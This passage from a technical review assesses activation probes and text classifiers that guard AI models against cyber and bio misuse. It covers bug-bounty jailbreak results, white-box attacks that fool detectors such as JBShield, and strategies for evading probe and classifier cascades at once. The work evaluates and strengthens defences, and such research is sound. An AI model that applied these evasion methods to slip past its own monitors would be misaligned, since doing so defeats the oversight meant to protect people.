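| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison of the first and last rows is useful. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and 22% of the attempts were on the newer one. If both were equally easy to break, the newer system would have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The result favours the newer system but could plausibly be due to chance.

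The cascade of two text classifiers is a better baseline for judging the value of adding a probe, because the older pair lacked an exchange classifier as well as a probe. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they found one in the ensemble with the probe. This is no evidence that the probe improved security, but it does suggest that replacing the first text classifier with a probe that uses far less compute did not dramatically reduce security.

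The intervals are too narrow because the attempts were not independent. People made about 114 attempts per hour of work, so many were probably automated or small variations on one idea. The campaigns also differed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions after the second campaign, raised the top reward, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Better information should have made the later systems easier to break, so the comparison may understate their improvement.

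Cunningham and colleagues also point out that 30 hours is the longest time to a first vulnerability among the four systems. This is a weak argument because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually come sooner than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The mean time for the text cascade was 33 hours.

The absence of a universal jailbreak should be treated with similar caution. Participants in the reward programme did not find one for the text cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

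Even so, these tests were harder than the one on collected attacks, because people with black-box access, like a real customer's, could adapt to the finished system. The results don't show how the one successful attack worked. It may have beaten only the probe, by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold, or it may have beaten both safeguards, if the probe escalated it and the probe and classifier together then cleared it.

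### Probes in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic has since used the same design against misuse of its models for hacking. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, probes had already monitored three categories of cyber use in that model, which is available only to vetted partners. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

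Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June, so the model needed safeguards that could block requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language-model classifier. Together they determine whether to block an exchange. On most services, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated attackers generated, and gave most weight to long, multi-step tasks.

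The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit flaws in a web browser's code. Their purpose was undisguised, but the flag came after an average of 27 steps. A system with 99% recall over a whole task can therefore still flag the task well after it starts.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfectly robust. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. This doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's expectation, since getting one question answered is easier than completing a long attack, and the classifiers had trained mainly on long attacks.

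Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages with one difference in wording. In the June description, the probe escalates traffic it flags as suspicious, and in the September one it escalates anything "cyber related". If this reflects a real change, the probe has become more of a topic detector. It would then resemble the first classifier in OpenAI's safeguards, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, uses little compute and only checks whether a conversation is about biology.

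Detecting the topic would be a serious fault in a probe that blocked users by itself, but it may be an advantage in a first stage, because an attacker would have to hide the whole subject, which is harder than hiding a bad intention. However, the classifier then has to check far more harmless requests. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that the system will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch.

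Anthropic also uses linear probes to find examples for its tests. For one evaluation of how the safeguards treat searches for software flaws, it sampled real traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the sample. This is a practical way to find rare examples, but the sample will contain few exchanges that those probes miss. If the blocking probe has similar blind spots, the evaluation will overstate its performance.

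Two other tests let an attacker adapt. In the first, a language model without safety training could call the guarded model up to 400 times for each hacking task. It found out whenever the safeguards blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. A task counted as complete only if an automatic check confirmed that the attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

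In the second, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. Its testers did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed all 11. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into separate requests that were each defensive or educational. Such a request looks harmless as text, and the model is unlikely to represent it as harmful, so a probe and a text classifier that judge requests one at a time could both let it through even when they work as intended.

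## Google's probe and language-model cascade for Gemini

Anthropic's probe escalates the exchanges that look most suspicious. A probe can instead classify clearly harmful and clearly harmless exchanges on its own and send only the uncertain ones to a text classifier. Google DeepMind tested this approach, called routing by uncertainty, on requests for help with cyberattacks.

McKenzie and colleagues had tried a simple version in 2025 with their probes for high-stakes conversations. They ranked the conversations by the probe's score and had a language model also score those closest to the middle of the ranking. They averaged the two scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, checking 40% of the conversations this way worked as well as running that model alone on all of them. No combination beat the strongest language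 model, which had 70 billion parameters, but some came close with far less computation.

The classifier that improved the results despite being less accurate than the probe was a fine-tuned model with only one billion parameters. Simple arithmetic shows when this can happen. Suppose the errors in the probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1, those in the classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of the error in the average is

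(1² + 1.5² + 2 × 1 × 1.5 × ρ) / 4 = (3.25 + 3ρ) / 4

This is lower than the probe's own variance of 1 only if ρ is below 0.25. A weaker classifier is therefore useful only if its errors are fairly different from the probe's, and it can't be too weak. When the researchers prompted the same small model instead of fine-tuning it, the combination did much worse than the probe alone.

McKenzie and colleagues would not recommend this routing for a real service, where a high score would lead to further checks instead of a final verdict. Also, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was roughly where the two groups met. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the conversations in the middle would be almost all harmless, and running the language model on them would be mostly wasted.

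### The two-threshold rule

Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by using two thresholds instead of the middle of the ranking. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides on prompts that score in between. The table shows an example with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9.

| Prompt | Probe's score | Result |
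|---|---|---|
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | 0.03 | Allowed without the language model |
| Explain how a famous data breach happened | 0.55 | The language model reads the prompt and allows it |
| Break into a named company's network | 0.97 | Blocked without the language model |

In Google's system, the language model can overrule the probe when the probe's score is in the middle range, and the probe can block a prompt by itself. Anthropic's system instead averages the two scores.

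To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with the language model judging every prompt, then work out what would change if the probe took over some of them. If the system simply allows the k prompts with the lowest scores, the total error changes by

L(k) = Σ (loss from allowing the prompt − loss from the language model's decision)

where the sum runs over those k prompts. A similar sum, R(k), covers blocking the k prompts with the highest scores. Each threshold can be set separately because the two changes simply add up.

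L(k) can be negative, so a cascade can have a lower total error than the language model it relies on. Suppose the 10,000 lowest-scoring prompts include two attacks, and the language model would catch both but also block 25 harmless prompts. Allowing all 10,000 lets two attacks through and removes 25 false alarms. The researchers weighted false alarms heavily, so such a trade can lower the total error.

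The probe read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best language model for the second stage was the same model, prompted to detect misuse. It did better in the cascade than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. Using the protected model as its own classifier avoids the problem of a weaker text classifier failing to interpret text that the protected model can. But both stages then depend on what the same model has learned, so both might miss a kind of attack that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

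### Short attacks in long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request can be a single sentence before, after or between large amounts of code. Averaging a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes that sentence's effect. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 4 and each harmless token scores −3. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the average is about 1.7, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −2.999, almost the same as the −3 for a prompt with no harmful request.

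An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this may not be enough. If it gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens still have less than 2% of the total weight, and the score is about −2.9.

Kramár and colleagues tried taking the highest token score instead. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each:

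score = max over j of v₁·y(j) + max over j of v₂·y(j) + …

Here y(j) is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the heads' weights. Harmless tokens can't lower a maximum, but a long prompt creates many more chances for a false positive. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger a flag, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one.

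The probe design Google selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average as the score. A harmful passage that fills a window gets the same score in a long prompt as in a short one, and averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
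| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

These results show that attention probes flag too few long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the probes flag too many. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but required 22 times the resources. The selected probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

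The researchers list 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but there may have been only 231, since nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 231. In that case, the selected probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, so the difference could be partly luck.

In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used the highest-scoring token or window did worse than probes that averaged over the conversation, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole context. But in a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues list high-stakes content inside harmless text among the cases that confused their averaging probe. The better design seems to depend on whether the harm is in one passage or spread throughout the text.

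Asking the model to classify each input can also help probes with unfamiliar inputs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added this request after the input and applied a probe to the resulting activations, which consistently improved detection on benchmarks that were not in the training data. Even a request with no meaningful criterion improved how well the probe ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones, and naming the real criterion helped at low false positive rates. The tests used ordinary chat prompts, so they don't show whether the method would work on long documents or multi-turn conversations.

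### The test data and the error measure

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 prompts, made up of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They also describe training on harmless cybersecurity questions, though these don't appear in the count. The training data for the main probes included no long prompts or jailbreaks.

The researchers set the thresholds on a separate validation set and measured the final results on a test set, with no prompt in more than one set. They also changed the kind of prompt between sets. For example, none of the ordinary prompts in the validation set involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. Testing on a different kind of prompt gives a better idea of how a probe would perform on a new product than testing on more of the same data.

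The test set had nine parts. Four contained harmless prompts: short ordinary ones, long ordinary ones, and cybersecurity questions in single messages and in conversations. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks, existing jailbreaks and attacks from automated red-teaming. The overall error is a weighted average of the nine error rates:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The overall error gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on short ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed jailbreaks. This weighting makes sense for a product with very few attackers among its users, but a system can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks.

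| Measure | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
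| Overall error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

Kramár and colleagues claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but its overall error was 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The claim may date from an earlier version of the measure, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Which is better therefore depends on how much weight a company gives to missed attacks.

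The reported totals also don't match the formula, which gives about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash when applied to all nine published error rates. Flash still has the lower error, but the exact reported totals may be unreliable.

### What the cascade gained

According to Kramár and colleagues, a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts it sends to Flash.

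The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash. For the version with the lowest error, the share is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same to check, one fiftieth of the cost would correspond to sending 2%. The lower cost could refer to a version that sends fewer prompts to Flash, or the prompts sent could be shorter than average.

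The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The 95% intervals for most versions of the cascade overlap, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the versions rank. They also compared many pairs of thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best pair look slightly better than it would on new data. They don't consider this a serious problem because they varied only one setting.

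The intervals for probes and language models also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much its result would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions from random starting points and kept the best. A language model's interval shows the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. The probe intervals leave out this uncertainty, so they are probably too narrow.

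For the cascade's intervals, the researchers approximate its error as

(1 − f) × probe's error + f × language model's error

where f is the share of prompts sent to the language model. With f = 8%, this gives 2.6%, which is worse than Flash's 2.04%. The formula would be right if the system sent prompts to Flash at random. The cascade can beat Flash only because it sends prompts on which the probe is more likely to be wrong, so the formula is a poor guide to the cascade's uncertainty.

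### Jailbreaks and automated red-teaming

The probe missed far fewer existing jailbreaks than Flash, but Flash missed far fewer automated red-teaming and multi-turn attacks. This suggests they have different weaknesses, but Kramár and colleagues don't report what share of attacks both missed. For the red-teaming attacks, it could be anywhere from zero to 20.7%.

To create these attacks, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request to disguise it. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automated grader also compared the reply with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if the reply was at least as harmful as that answer.

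The researchers call the method adaptive, but for the main results the attacker made a single attempt at each request and got no feedback. They had first tried giving the attacker ten turns and telling it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and the model. This worked no better than repeating the first turn from a fresh start. The reason may be a weak attacker more than strong safeguards, since attackers that Shah and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning broke undefended models almost every time.

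Better instructions raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 26% per attempt. At the higher rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time if every request were equally hard.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite researchers who argue that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

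### Doubtful cases and confident mistakes

Sending prompts to the language model when the probe is uncertain helps with borderline cases, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. But an attacker aims for a very low probe score, because the language model never receives prompts that the probe clears. The same is true of the second stage in Anthropic's system.

A cascade can therefore have a lower overall error than its language model and still miss more attacks. Out of 100 red-teaming attacks, the selected probe alone would miss about 42 and Flash alone about 21. If 30 of the probe's 42 misses scored below the lower threshold, they would never reach Flash, and the cascade would miss at least 30. Its overall error could still be lower than Flash's if it raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. The researchers report the cascade's total error but not how many attacks of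 each kind it missed, so we can't tell whether this happened.

Lowering the threshold would send more of these attacks to Flash, at a higher cost.

Both stages monitored only the prompt, so neither could catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looked harmless. Kramár and colleagues consider training probes on replies an important next step. They included conversations in their tests but did not study whether a probe could stop a reply partway through.

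### Deployment at Google and OpenAI

The findings informed Google's use of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't specify which probe design Google deployed or whether a language model checks cases where the probe's result is uncertain, so the test results may not apply to the deployed system.

Google's later descriptions are more general. Google's (2026) responsible AI update mentions safety filters outside the model that identify, filter out or steer content. These filters could read text, activations or both. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, and that safeguards remain active.

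OpenAI's biology safeguards begin with a topic classifier, but its cyber safeguards no longer rely only on text, so they can't serve as a text-only comparison with Google's cascade. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. The announcement doesn't explain whether these classifiers pass suspicious traffic to a text classifier or make decisions themselves.

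It also gives no miss rate for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. The tests were likewise run without the classifiers that guard the model in production, so the results don't show how much protection the activation classifiers add.

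## Attackers who must pass a probe and a text classifier at once

An attacker who wants help from a guarded model has to meet four conditions with the same prompt. The model has to answer, its activations have to look harmless to the probe, and the text has to look harmless to the classifier. The answer also has to be good enough to use. The share of attempts that succeed is

P(answers) × P(passes probe | answers) × P(passes classifier | answers, passes probe) × P(useful | all three)

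where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The model answers 400, the probe misses 100 of those, the classifier misses 30 of those 100, and 12 of the 30 answers are useful. The success rate is 40% × 25% × 30% × 40% = 1.2%.

The formula doesn't assume that the conditions are independent, because each share counts only the attempts that met the earlier conditions. Testing the probe and the text classifier separately can't measure these shares. A text classifier that misses 5% of ordinary jailbreaks might miss 30% of those that get past the probe, or none of them.

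### When the conditions conflict

Encoded messages get past text classifiers but can still produce a clear signal for a probe. The white-box attacks on Llama-3 fooled probes, but the resulting text was plainly harmful. Evading detection can also make the answer worse, as it did on the SQL tasks and when models answered science questions in encoded text.

But a single change can sometimes help an attacker meet several conditions at once. Persuasion prompts can make the model less likely to refuse and both the probe and the classifier less likely to flag the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, more than half of the successful persuasion prompts got past both the probe and the text classifier, although the attack targeted neither.

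In a simple model, an attacker has to lower a prompt's score by 5 points on the probe and 4 points on the classifier. One kind of edit lowers the probe's score by one point, and another lowers the classifier's score by one point. Each edit also raises the other score by c points, so the attacker needs 9 / (1 − c) edits in total.

| Side effect of each edit on the other score, c | Edits needed |
|---|---|
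| −0.5 (each edit helps with both) | 6 |
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 1 or more | No number is enough |

Real scores don't change this evenly, and c probably differs between kinds of attack. An attacker will look for the kind with the lowest c, so a strong conflict for one kind, such as encoded text, doesn't protect a system if another kind, such as persuasion, avoids that conflict.

### What the attacker learns from each attempt

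An attacker's chance of meeting all the conditions also depends on the feedback each attempt gives.

| Access | Model's refusal | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and exact effects of any change | Weights and exact score | Weights and exact score |
| Grey-box | Replies, sometimes with token probabilities | Sometimes a score or verdict | Sometimes a score or verdict |
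| Black-box | Replies and refusals | Nothing separate | Nothing separate, unless the service reports which safeguard acted |

The probe's score is usually the hardest for an attacker to get. A company computes it from activations on its own machines and has no reason to show it to customers. Anyone can download a text classifier such as Llama Guard 3 and test messages on it in private. The downloaded classifier is a rough substitute for the company's own, which may score the messages differently. An attacker would need the protected model's activations to build a substitute for the probe, and companies don't release those for closed models. Keeping the probe secret helps less with an open model, because the attacker can train a similar one.

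An attacker who can tell which defenses an attempt got past can work on them one at a time. Suppose a random change has a one in 100 chance of getting past each of the model's refusal, the probe and the classifier. An attacker who sees each result can get past all three in about 300 tries, provided that getting past one doesn't undo progress on another, while an attacker who sees only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million tries if the three are independent. This gives companies a reason to use the same refusal message whichever safeguard stopped the request.

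*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) shows that an attacker can find a probe's mistakes from its verdicts alone. An ordinary language model proposed inputs without using the probe's weights. Among other errors, this search found that a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations could miss important administrative tasks described as procedures and could flag cheap purchases surrounded by legal language. The paper calls this black-box access, but a customer of a commercial service would not normally see the probe's verdict. The search also had to fool only the probe, without having to get past a refusal or a text classifier.

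*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, claimed that activation monitors resisted attack better than text classifiers whatever the attacker could see, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. The later white-box attacks on Llama-3 don't refute the claim about resistance to attack, because text classifiers can fail just as badly, as WildGuard did in Eiras and colleagues' tests. But uncorrelated errors on a fixed set of attacks don't predict the result of an attack aimed at both safeguards at once.

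### JBShield's two scores

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads the protected model's activations at the last token of the prompt. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high:

flag if s(harm) ≥ T₁ and s(jailbreak) ≥ T₂

JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test with white-box access and 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and JBShield did not flag the prompt.

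The headline success rate of 53.4% is a share of the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate attack. The table converts the published rates into successes per 100 requests.

| Target of the attack | Requests with a candidate attack | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal only | 98 | 6 |
| The detector only, best version | 94 | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 47 |
| Both, after one recalibration of JBShield | 92 | 59 |

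Attacks that targeted only the model's refusal nearly always set off the detector. Derya and Sunar conclude that an attacker does best by targeting both the refusal and the detector, but by this count the combined attack did no better than the best attack on the detector alone. Attacks that looked harmless to this detector often also got an answer from the model.

When its scores are high, JBShield can also change the activations to push the model back towards refusing. With this turned on, 27 of 100 requests still succeeded in the headline setting.

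The rule's main weakness was that it flagged a prompt only when both scores were high. The combined attack worked by lowering the harm score alone, and the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every candidate. A rule that flagged a prompt when either score was high would have caught all of them, but it would also flag more harmless prompts, and an attacker who knew the rule would change the attack. A system that pairs a probe with a text classifier has the same weakness if it blocks a message only when both flag it.

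### The repaired detector

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates the distance from these numbers to a cluster of harmless prompts and to a cluster of plainly harmful ones:

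M = min(d(harmless), d(harmful))

RTV flags a prompt if M exceeds a threshold, which means the prompt resembles neither group. It lets ordinary harmful requests through, because they fall within the harmful group, and relies on the model to refuse them.

RTV caught all 164 test prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield when its false positive rate was set to 5%, and 81% of them when it was set to 1%. It did worse on an existing attack in which a language model rewrites the request in natural prose, catching 58% at the 5% setting, compared with 77% for JBShield.

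The researchers next attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% interval roughly 3% to 14%) and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

Derya and Sunar attribute the low rate to a conflict between two conditions. They argue that the attack has to push activations away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but that harmless prompts are aligned with that direction. This doesn't fit the paper's definition, in which the refusal direction runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Moving away from it should make a request look more harmless, as Arditi and colleagues found with their adversarial suffix. The paper's plots show harmless prompts aligned with the direction and harmful ones pointing away from it, so a sign was probably reversed somewhere. With either sign, weakening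 refusal and looking harmless should require moving activations the same way.

The printed formula for the attack on RTV also rewards the search for moving away from the harmless cluster, although the text describes it as moving closer. If the code matched the formula, the attack partly worked against its own goal, and the 7% figure could greatly understate what an informed attacker can do.

Other measurements in the paper better support some kind of conflict. In the attacks on JBShield, the activations at the targeted layer ended up between the harmless and harmful groups, but by the last layer they had moved back towards the harmful group. Hiding the request at one layer therefore didn't hide it at later ones, which fits the loss of correct SQL that Bailey and colleagues saw when their monitors covered more layers.

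When an attacker adds a meaningless suffix to a harmful request, the request is still in the text that a classifier receives. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all of the successful suffix attacks. Derya and Sunar describe text classifiers as blind to meaningless suffixes, but they did not test one.

### Detectors that follow a prompt through the layers

Like RTV, which also dates from 2026, the work of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aimed to make internal detectors harder to fool by covering more layers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, they first attacked four existing detectors with white-box access, then attacked their own new detector, MTK.

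MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the first of those ten ranks is 41. MTK then checks whether the sequence of averages across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

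The table gives the results of informed attacks. The researchers set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 5%, and the measured rates were between 3% and 9%.

| Detector | What it reads | Llama-2-7B, attack success | Llama-2-7B, recall | Vicuna-7B, attack success | Vicuna-7B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 81% | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| SaP | Position relative to a safe region | 62% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
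| HSF | Final-layer activations | 67% | 28% | 90% | 0% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients for the prompt | 57% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| MTK | Nearest neighbours at every layer | 72% | 76% | 88% | 85% |

An attack counts as successful here if the model gives a harmful answer, whether or not the attack is detected. To estimate how many attacks both succeeded and escaped detection, Zhang and colleagues multiply the success rate by the detector's miss rate. For MTK on Llama-2, a 72% success rate and a 24% miss rate give an estimate of 17%.

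The product is right only if MTK catches successful attacks as often as failed ones. If recall was measured on all attempts, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 24%. Luo and colleagues found that a different internal detector had much lower recall on successful attacks, so the true share for MTK could be higher than 17%. Where recall is zero, every successful attack escapes, so the assumption doesn't matter.

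MTK's advantage may also reflect a weaker attack. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly calculate which small edit will improve them and must use a smoother approximation. Bailey and colleagues faced the same difficulty with TED. Zhang and colleagues reported the version of each attack that got the most harmful answers, rather than the one that got the most undetected harmful answers. This choice makes little difference for detectors with recall near zero, but it could make MTK look better than it is.

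Zhang and colleagues' comparison again leaves out text classifiers. They list Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers among existing defences, but consider adaptive attacks on these classifiers not directly comparable with attacks on internal detectors.

### The response-time probe

Some internal detectors classify the prompt before the model replies. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) instead proposes a probe that reads activations at the first few tokens of the reply, and tests it against attacks selected to lower its score. According to a note added to the paper's second version, errors in the evaluation code mean that none of the empirical results are supported. The paper still reports the original results, including those for the selected attacks, but they should not count as evidence for or against the probe.

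Mitra maintains that the theoretical argument survives. It concerns defences that act only when activations at one layer fall outside a region considered harmless:

intervene if align(h, R) < τ

Here h is the activation, R is the harmless region and τ is the threshold. An attack that keeps h inside R never triggers the defence, even if the defence checks every token.

This is true by definition, and it applies equally to a text classifier, which passes any text that scores below its threshold. It is harder to establish whether an attacker can keep the activations inside the region and still get a harmful answer. Mitra's proof sketch addresses this for one kind of attack, but it relies on the paper's own measurements, which the note no longer supports. The argument is therefore a reason to cover more than one layer, but not evidence that any particular defence will fail.

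### Moving an attack from an open model to a closed one

Except in the test with a prompted language model, these attacks required access to the model's weights. Customers of a closed service might develop an attack on an open model, using a probe they train themselves and a downloaded text classifier, and then try it on the service. The attack would have to work against a different model, probe and classifier.

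Derya and Sunar note that earlier work found adversarial suffixes that transferred from open models to closed ones, although those suffixes only had to overcome the model's refusal. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks on one probe often worked against other probes on the same model, but left open whether such attacks would work against probes on a model the attacker couldn't inspect.

Whether an attack works on another model may depend on how it fools the probe. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, most of the evasion came from the wording of the replies. An attack that relies on the exact activations of a single model probably wouldn't transfer to another. An attack based on wording plausibly could, but a text classifier also reads the wording and might detect the attack.

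### Anthropic's remark about probes and black-box attacks

An attacker who can make many attempts can succeed even when the system hides its scores. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that an automated attack can get past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether each message is flagged. They tested the Anthropic system that was guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began its shadow test of the probe and classifier on that model's traffic. The attack therefore probably faced only text classifiers.

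After reproducing the attack, Anthropic told the researchers that probe-based classifiers "may be more resistant" to it than text classifiers, and suggested that inputs that fool a probe may be harder to find. This would be important if true, because the attackers have the same access as ordinary customers.

There is very little evidence for this claim so far. An appendix to the paper attributes it to "preliminary analysis" and gives no success rates, number of attempts or description of the probe. The suggested explanation mostly restates the claim, because calling a classifier resistant means that inputs that fool it are hard to find. Bailey and colleagues also had difficulty finding text attacks that fooled their probes, which is consistent with the claim, but they used a different search method and a much smaller model.

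Even if the remark is right, it compares a probe with a text classifier and doesn't cover an attacker who must fool both. Adding the probe could make the attacker's search much harder or only slightly harder, depending on whether edits that fool one safeguard also help fool the other.

Davies and colleagues recommend that companies also monitor patterns across requests, because the attack triggers many flags while searching. This could help against an attacker who eventually finds a prompt that passes both safeguards, since the failed attempts would still be on record.

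### The experiment that would measure joint evasion

A brief search found no experiment that measured how often informed attackers succeed when they try to get past both a probe and an independent output classifier at once.

The closest tests don't show how well a probe and a text classifier hold up against an attacker who must pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards at once and did not test the pair separately. Anthropic did not report whether the one high-risk vulnerability in its paired system worked against both safeguards or only the probe.

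A company with both safeguards could run the missing experiment itself. It would set the thresholds so that together they block a fixed share of harmless traffic, such as 0.1%, and measure this rate separately on difficult harmless requests. Both safeguards would score every prompt and reply in full, even when the real system would stop early or skip the second stage.

Four groups of attackers would have the same time and number of attempts. The first would target only the model's refusal. The second would also target the probe, the third would target the refusal and the text classifier, and the fourth would have to overcome the refusal and fool both safeguards. The table shows invented results for 1,000 attacks per group, counting only attacks that got a useful harmful answer from the model.

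| Target, besides the model's refusal | Missed by probe | Missed by text classifier | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 100 | 150 | 40 |
| Probe | 600 | 50 | 30 |
| Text classifier | 80 | 700 | 60 |
| Both, if fooling one makes the other harder to fool | 150 | 200 | 10 |
| Both, if one change can fool both | 450 | 500 | 400 |

The first three rows are compatible with either of the last two, so attacks on each safeguard separately can't settle the question, however many the company collects. The company would also need to report how many attempts each group made to get its 1,000 answers, since a conflict might show up as fewer useful answers per attempt instead of more flags.

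If the attacks were independent, 1,000 attacks would be more than enough to tell the last two rows apart. The 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8% for 10 joint bypasses and about 37% to 43% for 400. But if the 1,000 attacks came from 20 strategies, they would be closer to a sample of 20 independent attacks.

People, or an automated judge unrelated to the text classifier under test, would have to decide which answers were harmful. Otherwise the test would miss harmful answers that the classifier fails to recognise. To check whether the answers were useful, the company could try the same attacks on harmless technical tasks with answers it can verify, as Bailey and colleagues did with SQL.

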